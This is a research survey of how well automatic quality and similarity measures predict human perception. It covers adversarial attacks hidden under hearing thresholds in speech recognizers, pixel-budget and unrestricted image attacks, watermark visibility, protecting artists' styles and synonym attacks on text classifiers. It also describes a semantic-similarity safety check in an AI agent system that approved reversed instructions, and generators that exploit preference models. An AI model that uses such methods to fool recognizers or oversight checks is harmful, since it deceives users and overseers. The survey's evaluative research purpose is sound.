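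Quality metrics make different errors on neural codecs, which may also invent detail that was never in the picture. Streaming Learning Center's *When Metrics Mislead*, a trade article, describes a viewing study of the image codec JPEG AI in which most metrics overrated its quality. VMAF's rank correlation with viewers' judgments was 0.93 over all the codecs and 0.90 for JPEG AI. NEG's rose from 0.94 to 0.96, the highest of any metric, although Netflix had not designed it for such codecs. The article also reports that VMAF underrated a neural video codec called Deep Render. Compared with a conventional encoder, Deep Render saved 45% of the bits at equal quality as judged by viewers, but only 3% as measured by VMAF. An engineer therefore can't correct VMAF's scores for neural codecs by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

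In June 2026 Netflix released a new version of VMAF. Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *VMAF v1* that they had found the old version too tolerant of visible compression artifacts such as blockiness, so they added a penalty for impairments. thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, an unsigned summary of the announcement, reports that the new version also limits enhancement gain by default to preserve the filmmakers' creative intent. These changes address two of the known loopholes, but the attacks described above all predate them, so we don't yet know how well the new version holds up against an optimizer.

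### Image generators trained on human preference

A program that makes a picture from a written description has no original to compare the result with. Developers can instead train it with a preference model, a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of generated pictures.

Such a preference model is another no-reference proxy, so the experiments on quality predictors suggest that optimizing against it could cause similar problems. If people tend to choose the slightly more vivid of two pictures, the model can learn to score vivid pictures higher without learning that too much vividness looks bad, much as VMAF scores keep rising with contrast. A generator trained heavily on the model could then produce oversaturated, artificial-looking pictures that score higher than any that people chose.

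Pictures can also become uniform even if the preference model is perfectly accurate, because it scores each picture separately. Suppose a generator can make ten different portraits, nine of which score 8.0 and one 8.1. Its average score is 8.01 if it makes them equally often and 8.1 if it makes only the highest-scoring one. Tuning for the average score therefore favours repetition, and a viewer who sees only one portrait could not notice the loss of variety.

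A penalty for moving away from the original generator should limit both effects unless a large gain in the score outweighs it, but it would also reduce the improvement that people wanted. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest adding an adversarial network to this kind of training because it suppressed artifacts so well in super-resolution, but they have not tested the idea on image generators. An adversarial network that scores each picture separately would do little to prevent repetition, because each copy of a realistic portrait would still look like a real photograph.

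## Can people hear attacks on speech recognizers that are hidden under a hearing threshold?

A codec uses the masking threshold to hide rounding errors. Security researchers have used the same threshold to hide sound that makes a speech recognizer, the software that turns speech into text, transcribe a sentence nobody said. They add this sound to a recording, and people are supposed to hear only the original. The altered recording is an adversarial example, an input changed to make a machine misread it.

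In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that they could alter a recording to make a speech recognizer produce almost any sentence they chose. Their method limited how much each sample of the recording could change but didn't account for human hearing, and people could hear the changes.

### A penalty on the part people should hear

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used a hearing model instead. Their program searches for an added sound that makes this sum as small as possible:

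transcript error + α × excess

The transcript error measures how far the recognizer's output is from the target sentence, and α is a weight. To compute the excess, the program compares the level of the added sound at each frequency, p(k), with the masking threshold of the original recording, θ(k):

excess = average over all k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

Only added sound above the hearing threshold is penalized, so the search can add sound right up to the threshold. Because the penalty isn't a hard limit, some of the sound can also end up above the threshold.

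The average also doesn't show how the excess is spread across frequencies. The program uses 1,025 frequencies, so exceeding the threshold by 20 dB at ten of them gives about the same average excess, 0.2 dB, as exceeding it by 0.2 dB at all of them. Listeners are much more likely to hear the 20 dB excess.

The threshold is also cruder than a codec's because it has a single value per frequency for each stretch of 128 milliseconds and ignores how masking changes within that time. It could therefore allow audible noise just before a sudden sound, as with the castanets. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) point out in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* that the threshold treats every masking sound as a tone. Tones hide noise poorly, so this assumption makes the threshold stricter than a codec's.

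### Three questions about the same sounds

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online to listen to 100 of their altered recordings, all of which fooled the recognizer. Each person wore headphones, answered 20 questions of one type, and could replay the clips as often as they liked. The researchers excluded three people who got obvious control questions wrong.

| Question | Unaltered audio | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Attack with the hearing model |
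|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain noise? ("yes") | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of these two is the original? (correct) | 50% expected from guessing | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? ("yes") | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The hearing model clearly helped. When people heard one clip by itself, they reported noise in the new sounds only slightly more often than in clean speech, and the difference was not statistically significant. But if the remaining 77 people were split evenly among the three questions, each question got only about 500 answers, spread over several kinds of sound. A test that small could easily miss a real difference of a few percentage points.

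Listeners detected the added sound more easily when they could compare it with the original. They scored 66% correct, which corresponds to about 0.6 JND, so the average difference was below the usual threshold but still detectable. Listeners would also get this score if they clearly heard a difference in about a third of the pairs and guessed on the rest.

The gap is smaller on the third question. People called 24% of the altered pairs different, but they also called 15% of the identical pairs different. Because this is a yes/no question, cautious listeners may not have reported differences they only faintly suspected.

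Qin and colleagues consider the first question the most realistic, because the victim of an attack would not have the original. That is reasonable for a stranger's voice message, but less so for a song the listener knows well. Practice may also help, since people did about 3 percentage points better in the second half of the test.

When people compared the new sounds directly with Carlini and Wagner's, they chose the new ones as more natural 83% of the time. They chose the clean originals over Carlini and Wagner's sounds 82% of the time. The 66% result shows that the new sounds were not as good as the originals, but an engineer who had run only these two comparisons might have concluded that they were.

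### Surviving a room uses up the hidden space

These sounds worked only when the researchers fed the audio file directly into the recognizer. None of them produced the target sentence after a simulated room added echo. Qin and colleagues therefore searched for sounds that would work across many simulated rooms, first without the hearing model and then with it.

| Version of the attack | Success in simulated rooms | Listeners who heard noise | Original picked correctly |
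|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing model only | 0% | 23% | 66% |
| Built for rooms, no hearing model | 63% | 100% | 97% |
| Built for rooms, with the hearing model | 50% | 83% | 89% |

Only a limited amount of sound can be added below the masking threshold. That may be enough for an attack that has to work in one exact file. An attack that has to work after many different echoes needs a stronger added sound, part of which has to exceed the threshold. Using the hearing model can reduce this excess, but then the attack fails more often. For 19% of the sounds, the researchers found no version made with the hearing model that still worked reliably in the simulated rooms.

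In this second test, listeners heard noise in only 6% of the clean clips, compared with 19% in the first. Qin and colleagues think that people who had just heard obviously noisy clips were less likely to call a clean one noisy. Each type of attack should therefore be compared with the clean clips in the same test. By that comparison, listeners heard noise 77 percentage points more often in the sounds built for rooms than in clean clips, and 4 points more often in the others.

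A real room could also make the added sound audible even if it was properly hidden in the file, because the room may weaken the masking sound more than the added sound. Qin and colleagues calculated the threshold from the recording without echo and assumed that the room would affect both sounds about equally.

Ettenhofer et al. asked 25 colleagues and friends similar questions about their own attack, which used a fuller hearing model that distinguishes tones from noise. The listeners judged 36% of the altered clips clean, compared with 82% of the originals. They called 44% of the altered clips identical to their originals, compared with 90% for pairs that were truly identical. When the sounds also had to work in simulated rooms, the listeners judged only 6% clean and called none identical to the original. In a real office, those sounds almost never made the recognizer output the target sentence.

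The added sound was more audible here than in Qin's study, but the recognizers and listeners were different, so the hearing model may not be the reason. Comparing attacks with and without the hearing model within this study is more useful. With the model, the added sound was on average about 16 dB stronger relative to the speech, or roughly 37 times the power, yet people noticed it less. The share of clips judged clean rose from 14% to 36%, the share of pairs called identical rose from zero to 44%, and listeners ranked the quality much higher. Ettenhofer and colleagues conclude that the hearing model made the attack much harder to detect. The only test that showed no benefit asked listeners which clip was the original. They were right 80% of the time for both attacks, but the test had only about 50 answers for each and could have missed a modest difference.

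### Hearing noise without hearing the words

An attacker may care more about whether people hear the hidden command than whether they hear a faint noise. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) tested both, with attacks hidden using hearing thresholds from MP3 compression.

In the first test, 22 people typed out what they heard. They got 12.6% of the words wrong in both the original and the altered recordings, and nobody understood the hidden sentences. Some clips contained only the added sound, and people didn't recognize any speech in those either.

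The second experiment was a MUSHRA test with speech, music and birdsong. The researchers kept the results of 27 of the 30 listeners. The versions made with the hearing model scored significantly higher than the one made without it, but listeners usually rated the original higher still. In one of the nine comparisons, which used a recording of birds, the altered versions often scored about as high as the original.

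These ratings do not show that the hearing thresholds were wrong, because the added sound exceeded them, which the researchers deliberately allowed up to a set number of decibels. The table gives the recognizer's word error rate for the target sentence after a fixed amount of searching, so a low rate means a successful attack. The rate can exceed 100% when the recognizer adds extra words.

| Allowed excess over the threshold | Word error rate for the target sentence |
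|---|---|
| No hearing model | 2% |
| 40 dB | 11% |
| 20 dB | 36% |
| 10 dB | 93% |
| 0 dB | 138% |

A longer search usually succeeded even at 0 dB, but each step could add noise. Some of the added sound was still above the threshold, because changing one frequency can also change neighbouring frequencies. Listeners slightly preferred the 0 dB versions, but only the difference from the 40 dB versions was statistically significant.

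People who miss the words in an attack can still hear the added noise clearly, so the survey in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) also doesn't establish that its attack was hard to notice. The researchers told listeners that a voice was present and offered them eight possible phrases. For five of the six sounds, only one or two of 25 people chose the right phrase, fewer than the three or so expected from guessing. The researchers concluded that the sounds were almost unnoticeable. But according to Qin and colleagues, the added sound in this attack was often large and in one case stronger than the original audio.

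### A limit on loudness fails in the silences

Many attacks use no hearing model and only require the added sound to be much quieter than the speech. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested a common version of this rule, in which the loudest sample of the added sound must be at least 32 dB quieter than the loudest sample of the speech. For most of the spoken commands they altered, at least 90% of the recordings met this requirement.

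Eighteen people then heard the original and altered versions of a command, followed by one of the two again, and said which it was. Guessing would give 50% correct answers. They were right 97% of the time for quiet recordings, 92% for medium ones and 56% for loud ones. Each figure comes from 36 answers, so the true rate for loud recordings could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 72%.

The rule fails because a one-second clip of someone saying "stop" also contains near-silence before and after the word. The limit is based on the word's peak, but the word can't mask a hiss half a second later. When Vadillo and Santana compared average levels outside the word, most clips broke the 32 dB limit, and in about half of them the added sound was less than 20 dB below the background. A masking threshold calculated separately for each moment should catch much of this added sound.

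Each added sound also had to work on any recording of a given command, which made it harder still to hide. The researchers left sounds tailored to a single recording out of the listening test because they judged them undoubtedly imperceptible. The published version of the study, Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022), had 36 listeners and also concluded that the usual measures don't reliably indicate what people hear.

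### Staying well below the threshold

An attacker can compensate for a threshold that is somewhat too lenient by aiming below it. Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* because listeners in the earlier studies had heard the added sound. They attacked denoisers, programs that remove background noise from speech, and made them output gibberish. They lowered every threshold by at least 12 dB, to about a sixteenth of the power or less, accounted for masking over time, and used a hard limit instead of a penalty.

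Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers took the same kind of test as Vadillo and Santana's listeners, with 12 pairs of clips each. They answered correctly 59% of the time, which was not significantly above chance, though results varied considerably between people and between clips. Because everyone heard the same 12 pairs, the experimenters used a cautious statistical method, and they acknowledge that a less cautious one might have found a real difference. The result supports the claim that the sounds were hard to hear, but it does not show that nobody could hear them.

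The goal was also easier than Qin's, since any gibberish counted as success. For sounds that had to work after passing through a simulated room, the researchers could lower the thresholds by only 6 dB, and slight crackling became audible. If the search stayed within the lowered thresholds, the hearing model's original thresholds were more than 6 dB too high for those sounds.

Some recent work relies on the hearing model alone. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) played altered speech through a loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop. The paper reports success rates and word errors but no listening test, and remarks only that the added sound still came across as noise. Raising the weight on the masking penalty from 0 to 0.15 increased the success rate from 0% to 40%, which seems to contradict the trade-off between hiding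 a sound and making it robust. A longer search may explain the improvement, because the program raised the weight only after the attack had worked in all the simulated rooms, and the search for the 40% version took 11.5 hours instead of one.

*E2E-VGuard* (2025), a tool meant to protect voice recordings from misuse in speech synthesis, uses frequency masking to "ensure perturbations are imperceptible to the human ear". The listening tests above show that a masking term does not ensure this. The threshold can also be set very loosely. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) raises it by up to 40 dB, which allows up to 10,000 times as much power, although it also limits the total change separately.

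### A recognizer that ignores what people cannot hear

Attacks hidden under the threshold work only because recognizers respond to sound there. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) showed that an ordinary recognizer uses such sound even in normal speech. When they deleted everything below the masking threshold, the recognizer's word error rate rose from 5.9% to 8.7%.

They then trained a recognizer on speech from which they had removed the inaudible parts, along with everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. The recognizer removes the same parts from its input, so sound hidden there has no effect. To allow for errors in the hearing threshold, it can also remove sound up to a set margin above that threshold. The researchers attacked this recognizer with full knowledge of the defence.

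| Recognizer | Word error rate on normal speech | Successful attacks out of 50 | Speech level minus added sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, attacked with hidden sound | 5.90% | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Deletes sound below the threshold | 6.10% | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| The same, with a 6 dB margin | 6.45% | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| The same, with a 12 dB margin | 7.37% | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| The same, with a 14 dB margin | 7.83% | 0 | – |

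With no margin, every attack still succeeded, but the added sound had to be about 5 dB stronger. The paper's headline figure, an average increase of 24 dB, comes from the 12 dB margin, where only two attacks worked. At the 6 dB margin, which better represents a typical successful attack, the increase was about 13 dB, making the added sound roughly three times as powerful as the speech. Larger margins stop nearly all the attacks but make the recognizer less accurate.

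In a listening test with 355 people recruited online, the attacks on the defended recognizer were significantly easier to hear than those on the ordinary one. The researchers used the cleanest successful attacks on the 12 dB version, so unusually noisy examples did not exaggerate the difference.

However, the defence does not make the hidden command intelligible to people. Eisenhofer and colleagues want to force attackers to change a recording so much that people hear the command itself, but they leave that for future work. Their listeners could compare each recording with the original when rating its sound quality. Someone who heard the same noise at home, without the original, might think the loudspeaker was causing it.

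## Can people see adversarial changes to images that are meant to be invisible?

Many attacks on speech recognizers limit only how loud the added sound may be. Most attacks on image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph, similarly limit only how much each pixel may change. A digital photograph stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The attacker's perturbation budget, often written as epsilon (ε), is the most that any of these numbers may change. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

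Attackers use the budget as a stand-in for human perception, assuming that people won't notice a change that stays within it. It is easy to compute, and defenders can train a classifier to withstand every change of that size, but the budget is a crude predictor of what people see.

### What a pixel budget leaves out

Suppose random noise raises or lowers every value in a photograph by 8. The noise is four times as strong as the natural variation in a patch of clear sky, where the values have a standard deviation of 2, but only a fifth as strong as the variation in a patch of foliage with a standard deviation of 40. Both patches have the same budget and the same mean squared error, 64. SSIM's second fraction, which compares how the pixels vary, is about 0.51 for the sky and 0.98 for the foliage.

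People also see noise more easily in the sky. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) cites earlier research showing that intricate texture can hide large changes, while people are more sensitive to changes along edges. A pixel budget doesn't account for texture or edges.

The budget also doesn't account for the pattern of the change. Raising every pixel value by 8 makes a photograph slightly brighter, which few people would notice without the original. Raising the values by 8 in half the squares of a coarse grid and lowering them by 8 in the rest uses the same budget, but it would add a visible checkerboard to a sky in the photograph.

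Researchers have tried to replace the budget with better limits. In 2020, Zhao, Liu and Larson proposed one based on colour distance, which measures how different two colours look to people rather than how much their red, green and blue values differ. It allows larger numerical changes between colours that people can hardly tell apart, but if computed one pixel at a time, it is still the same for sky and foliage.

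Other researchers limited image changes using a neural-network score such as LPIPS, which responds to patterns as well as to single pixels. This kind of limit has the same weaknesses as the score. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) call perceptual limits more promising than pixel budgets but note that standard perceptual metrics do not always match what people see.

### Six attacks without a pixel budget

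Some attackers set no limit on how much the pixels can change. They may recolour a wall or redraw a background, on the theory that people will accept a large change if the picture still looks natural. Fazlija and colleagues tested six such attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators.

The researchers recruited people online and kept the 346 who passed a colour-vision test, picked out the modified picture in at least five of six practice pairs, and passed later attention checks. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 pictures altered by one of the attacks, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The pictures appeared one at a time, without the originals for comparison.

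| Attack | What it uses | People | Altered pictures | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | Colour | 61 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| cAdv | Colour | 61 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 50 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 74 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA | Diffusion model | 50 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 50 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

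The researchers counted an attack as imperceptible only if an equivalence test showed that the two averages differed by less than 0.2. They chose 0.2 because the average for real photographs could vary by almost that much between random groups of 50 raters. The smallest gap was more than five times this margin. A seventh attack, tested later with another 50 people, also failed, with a gap of 1.01.

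Real photographs got lower ratings when the altered ones were harder to spot. Viewers of AdvPP's pictures rated the real photographs at only 0.59 and took more than 8 seconds over each picture, compared with about 6 seconds for most of the other attacks. The average rating for altered pictures can therefore mislead on its own. SemanticAdv's pictures got slightly higher ratings than ACA's, but ACA's ratings were closer to those the same viewers gave real photographs. Clips with obvious noise similarly affected how Qin's listeners judged clean ones.

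These viewers knew that many of the pictures were altered, and the instructions had shown them what to look for, so people scrolling through pictures online would probably notice less. But the test was lenient in one respect, because a picture could pass by looking like a real photograph even if it no longer resembled its original. ACA's pictures only vaguely resembled their originals, and they failed despite this leniency, perhaps because ACA often made the main object look abstract.

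### How software rated the same pictures

The researchers also scored the pictures with eight automatic measures and combined the rankings. NCF, the attack that people found most visible, came first with 31 points. AdvPP, the least visible, came second to last with 17.

Seven of the eight measures use the features of a recognition network to compare the whole set of altered pictures with the set of real ones. Recolouring a lizard red leaves it recognizable as a lizard, which may be why NCF did so well. The size of the sets probably mattered too. The Fréchet distance, one of the seven, tends to be higher for small sets, and NCF produced about 2,700 successful pictures while AdvPP produced 241. Some of NCF's lead may therefore be unrelated to how its pictures look.

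A second comparison avoids that problem. The researchers compared people's average rating of each altered picture with its scores on 15 full-reference metrics. TOPIQ, the metric that agreed best overall, had a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.46 for SemanticAdv, but only 0.10 for AdvPP and −0.06 for cAdv. Many pictures had only two or three ratings each, which would weaken any correlation, but AdvPP's pictures had about ten each, so a shortage of ratings is unlikely to explain its low correlation.

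Fazlija and colleagues then gave the task to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can interpret pictures. Using it to rate all the pictures from one attack would cost at most about $5, compared with about £215 for a panel of people. The researchers gave the model the same scale and similar instructions, and counted an answer as correct if it was positive for a real photograph or negative for an altered one.

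| Pictures | GPT-4o correct | GPT-4o average | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 96% | 1.81 | 0.87 |
| NCF | 95% | −1.50 | −1.69 |
| cAdv | 90% | −1.41 | −1.67 |
| SemanticAdv | 89% | −0.91 | −1.06 |
| DiffAttack | 89% | −1.51 | −1.39 |
| ACA | 61% | −0.63 | −1.16 |
| AdvPP | 29% | 0.50 | −0.52 |

GPT-4o is useful as a first screen, because a picture that it flags is probably visibly altered. But it failed to flag most of AdvPP's pictures, even though people on average rated them as modified and the attackers had not optimized them to fool GPT-4o. A newer model might do better on the same pictures, but an attacker who used it as a proxy could search for changes it misses.

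### Was the classifier unusually hard to fool?

All six attacks targeted a classifier adversarially trained on pixel changes of up to 4/255. Such a classifier resists most small changes, so an attacker has to make larger ones. The researchers also chose photographs that the classifier recognized with high confidence, which probably made the attacks even harder. The changes might therefore be visible more because of the choice of target than because of any weakness in the attacks.

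This is a serious objection, and Fazlija and colleagues partly concede it. They found that NCF and cAdv changed colours more noticeably than in the sample pictures the attacks' designers published. They suggest that the designers may have chosen flattering samples, or that fooling the hardened classifier required stronger changes.

Hardening a network can make it much less vulnerable to small changes. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, attacked networks that identify bird species. An ordinary network was right about 74% of the time on unaltered photographs, but only 0.15% of the time after an attack with a budget of 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. A network of the same design, hardened by standard adversarial training, was right 35% of the time on unaltered photographs,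 28% at that budget and 5% at 8/255. These attacks had pixel budgets, but recolouring attacks may well need larger changes against a hardened network too.

To check whether their result depended on the target, Fazlija and colleagues ran the altered pictures through four ordinary classifiers. The number of classifiers a picture fooled had almost no relation to how visible people found the change, with rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08. But all the pictures came from attacks on the hardened classifier, so this check can't settle whether the target matters. To settle that, the researchers would need people to rate pictures made to fool an ordinary classifier.

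The ratings are still strong evidence against a general claim that these attacks are invisible. A hardened classifier is also a realistic target, since a company worried about attacks might well use one. But the same attacks might be much harder to see when the target is easier to fool.

### Budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8

Redgrave and Czajka also measured how often people notice changes made within a pixel budget. They recruited 330 people online and showed each one 50 pictures of birds, 224 by 224 pixels. The set contained ten photographs in five versions each, one unaltered and four altered with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. People said whether each picture was altered. The instructions had shown them an obvious example at 8/255 and a faint one at 1/255, each beside an unaltered picture.

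People almost always missed the faintest changes and did poorly at the two lowest budgets. They flagged most of the images altered at 4/255 and more than 80% of those altered at 8/255. Robustness researchers typically test at 8/255, so their tests often use changes that people can see. The evidence does support the claim that people usually don't notice changes at 1/255.

People flagged few pictures at 1/255, so they were not answering yes every time, even though that would have been right for the 80% of pictures that were altered. They may instead have been reluctant to say yes when unsure, which in a yes/no test could hide some sensitivity to changes of 1/255 or 2/255.

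Showing the same bird in five versions may have made the changes easier to notice, because people could compare a picture with a cleaner one they remembered. The results also apply only to pictures of birds at one small size. A survey that used pictures with more open sky, or let viewers zoom in, might have found higher detection rates at each budget.

### A patch that people rarely picked out

The best evidence for an invisible attack comes from Dutta and Zhang, who altered only a square covering 14% of each picture. Their method penalizes changes more where neighbouring pixels are nearly uniform than where they vary a lot, rather than setting a fixed pixel budget. It also changes red, green and blue together, which the researchers expected to be less noticeable than a change of colour.

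Twenty-eight people looked at 20 pairs of pictures, each consisting of an altered picture and its original. Half of the altered pictures came from the new method and half from an earlier method that could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. For each pair, people could answer that the left picture looked altered, the right one did, both did or neither did.

Viewers correctly picked out 4.2% of the pictures altered by the new method and 94.5% of those altered by the earlier one. Each figure comes from 280 answers, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The viewers were also well prepared to find faults, since all of them had a background in machine learning, 82% knew about adversarial examples, and they could see the original.

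But the comparison favors the new method, because the earlier one used twice the perturbation budget at which people in the bird survey had flagged changes in more than 80% of their answers. A change could be much harder to see than the earlier method's and still be detectable.

The option to answer "both look clean" also makes 4.2% hard to interpret, because a viewer might name a picture only when the evidence is very strong. In the statistical model behind the JND scale, a viewer who would get 75% right in forced choice could have a standard so strict that they name the altered picture only 4.2% of the time. With the same standard, they would name it 94.5% of the time if the change were about six JNDs. The results are therefore compatible with both a change of one full JND and a change that nobody could see.

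Mixing obvious and subtle changes in the same test may have encouraged this caution. After seeing a square full of noise, a viewer might reasonably call an image with a faint irregularity clean.

### What each test could detect

The three studies reached different results partly because they asked different things of their viewers.

| Study | What people saw | What helped them notice | What could hide a visible change |
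|---|---|---|---|
| Fazlija and colleagues | One picture at a time | Practice pairs, a scale that records mild suspicion | No original to compare |
| Redgrave and Czajka | One picture at a time | The same photograph in five versions | A yes/no answer, small pictures |
| Dutta and Zhang | The altered picture and its original | Expert viewers, direct comparison | The "both clean" option, obvious patches in the same test |

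Viewers in the first study noticed the changes without having the originals for comparison, so a more sensitive test could only have strengthened that result. The low detection rates in the other two studies are less conclusive because neither test forced viewers to choose between an altered picture and its original.

The target networks also differed. Dutta and Zhang used networks without adversarial training, so smaller changes could succeed. Their patch may be as hard to see as they report, but a patch that fools an adversarially trained classifier might be visible.

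### Watermarks that viewers should not see

Companies also alter pictures for benign reasons. An invisible watermark lets a detector identify a picture as AI-generated and is meant to go unnoticed by viewers. Google's system, SynthID-Image, has marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe its training goal as reliable detection subject to a limit on the perceptual difference, the same kind of constraint that an attacker uses.

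The watermark also has to survive compression, cropping and colour filters. A stronger mark survives better and can carry more information, but it is easier to see. The speech attacks built for echoing rooms faced the same trade-off.

In one of two visibility tests, used during development, the developers looked at an original and its watermarked version side by side and tried to pick the watermarked one. They aimed for a score within 10 percentage points of chance, or 40% to 60%. A true score of 60% corresponds to about 0.4 just-noticeable differences (JND), so a watermark could meet the target and still be slightly detectable. But the developers knew what the marks looked like, could zoom in, and chose pictures that were hard to watermark, so few other viewers would be likely to do better.

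For the other test, the developers hired outside raters to look at one picture at a time and report any faults. This is closer to ordinary use, because people who receive an AI-generated picture have no unmarked version to compare it with. The developers considered a watermark invisible if raters did not report faults significantly more often in marked pictures than in unmarked ones.

This test was large enough to be informative, although a lack of significant difference doesn't prove that two sets of pictures look the same. Gowal and colleagues collected 5,000 ratings of watermarked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked ones for each of eight methods. If raters reported faults in 20% of unmarked pictures and all ratings were independent, a difference of about 1.6 percentage points would be statistically significant. A smaller difference could still matter at Google's scale, since 1% of ten billion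 is 100 million.

SynthID-O, a version Google offers to partners, had the smallest increase in reported faults of the eight methods. The researchers add that trained raters could spot the watermarks of all the other methods when comparing nearly identical pictures side by side. These favourable results come from the company that makes the system, and they are for the partner version, not the one Google uses in its own products.

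Automatic metrics missed some visible faults here too. Two competing watermarks, VideoSeal 0.0 and TrustMark-Q, scored well on these metrics but poorly with the raters. The researchers say such metrics can miss obvious faults, especially small ones. A person may look straight at a blemish in one corner, even though it hardly changes an average over the whole picture.

The developers had particular trouble with black-and-white photographs, logos in a few flat colours, slow gradients and sparse drawings. These pictures have little texture to hide a change. They are also rare in the photo collections researchers use to develop perceptual metrics, but common among the pictures people ask image generators to make. Gowal and colleagues note that leaving some kinds of picture unmarked would make it easier to keep the watermarks on the rest both robust and invisible.

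### Alterations that protect an artist's style

Artists can alter their pictures before posting them so that an image generator trained on the pictures learns the wrong style. *Glaze* (2023) describes a program that does this and uses LPIPS to limit the visible change. The program penalizes LPIPS distances above a set budget, usually 0.05, but the finished picture can still exceed it.

The researchers surveyed 1,156 artists, and over 92% found the changes small enough not to disrupt the value of their art. Up to 8%, or about 90 people, did not. More than 88% said they would like to use the program. This is good evidence that artists accept the changes. *Glaze* also calls the changes unnoticeable to the human eye, but the 92% figure does not establish that, because artists could have seen the changes and tolerated them for the sake of protection.

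Ahn, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models*, write that existing protections still leave noticeable traces. They found that protecting a style takes stronger and more widespread changes than fooling a classifier. A program cannot simply confine the changes to textured areas, because an image generator can learn the style from the unaltered areas. When the researchers protected only the face in each picture, the generator imitated the artist's style more closely than when they protected the whole picture.

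Their own program therefore alters the whole picture, but more weakly where a map of predicted JNDs indicates that people would see the changes. They tried five such maps, based on features such as brightness and local contrast. Each one reduced the visible change, measured by DISTS, from 0.212 without a map to between 0.169 and 0.175. Protection weakened slightly, from a score of 299 to between 273 and 285. No single map was best for every artwork, so the program adjusts the mix of maps for each picture.

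The DISTS figures can't show how much less people would notice the changes, because DISTS can score leftover noise as if it were fine texture. An artist would be most likely to see that noise in the smooth parts of a painting.

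## Do readers notice text that software rates as unchanged or as human-written?

A sound or a picture can change too slightly for anyone to perceive, but text has no clear equivalent, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. The smallest change to text is a different letter or word, which anyone who has both versions can see. Researchers who alter text to fool a classifier usually want readers to take the same meaning from the new version, find no new grammatical errors and not suspect that anyone has altered it. A perceptual proxy for text has to predict all of this.

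### How a wrong word keeps a high similarity score

Most programs compare the meanings of two texts by converting each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which defines a direction in a space with many dimensions. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so identical directions score 1. The program accepts a change if the score is above a fixed threshold.

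A very simple program could score how similar two texts are by giving each word its own direction, at right angles to all the others, adding up the directions in each text, and comparing the sums. An invented restaurant review might read, "Our waiter was patient with two noisy children and brought everything quickly." Replacing "patient" with "outpatient" makes the sentence nonsense, but 11 of the 12 words are unchanged, so the score is 11/12, or about 0.92. Replacing it with "impatient" also gives 0.92, although that version reads naturally and has the opposite meaning. "My loud kids never bothered the server, who fed us fast" means nearly the same as the original but scores 0 because it shares no words with it. In a passage of 50 different words, one wrong word would leave the score at 0.98.

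Real programs do much better because they give related words similar directions and take context into account, but they can make the same kind of mistake. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes a long sentence saying that funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity to the original of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a safety check in an AI agent system that was supposed to catch rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The check missed all 56 such changes. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96 for similarity, far above the 0.60 needed to pass. Raising the threshold would have helped little, because faithful rewrites scored in much the same range as harmful ones. Better embeddings helped. When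 a reversal and a paraphrase shared equally many words with the original, the two best programs scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. These figures are approximate because they come from small sets of examples.

### Synonyms that people did not accept

Morris and colleagues rechecked two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Both replace words in a review with supposed synonyms until a classifier mislabels a positive review as negative or a negative one as positive. In one case, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction".

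TextFooler's designers had also asked people to check its output (*Is BERT Really Robust?*, 2019), but they used only two judges per task and asked them whether the two sentences were similar. Morris and colleagues argue that people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Asking about similarity can therefore miss the same changes in meaning that the software misses.

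They instead asked ten people per example to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. The researchers wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

In another test, people read sentences from film reviews one at a time and said whether each was real or computer-altered. They said 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 19% of the real ones were altered. This gives a d′ of about 1.07, or slightly more than one just-noticeable difference (JND).

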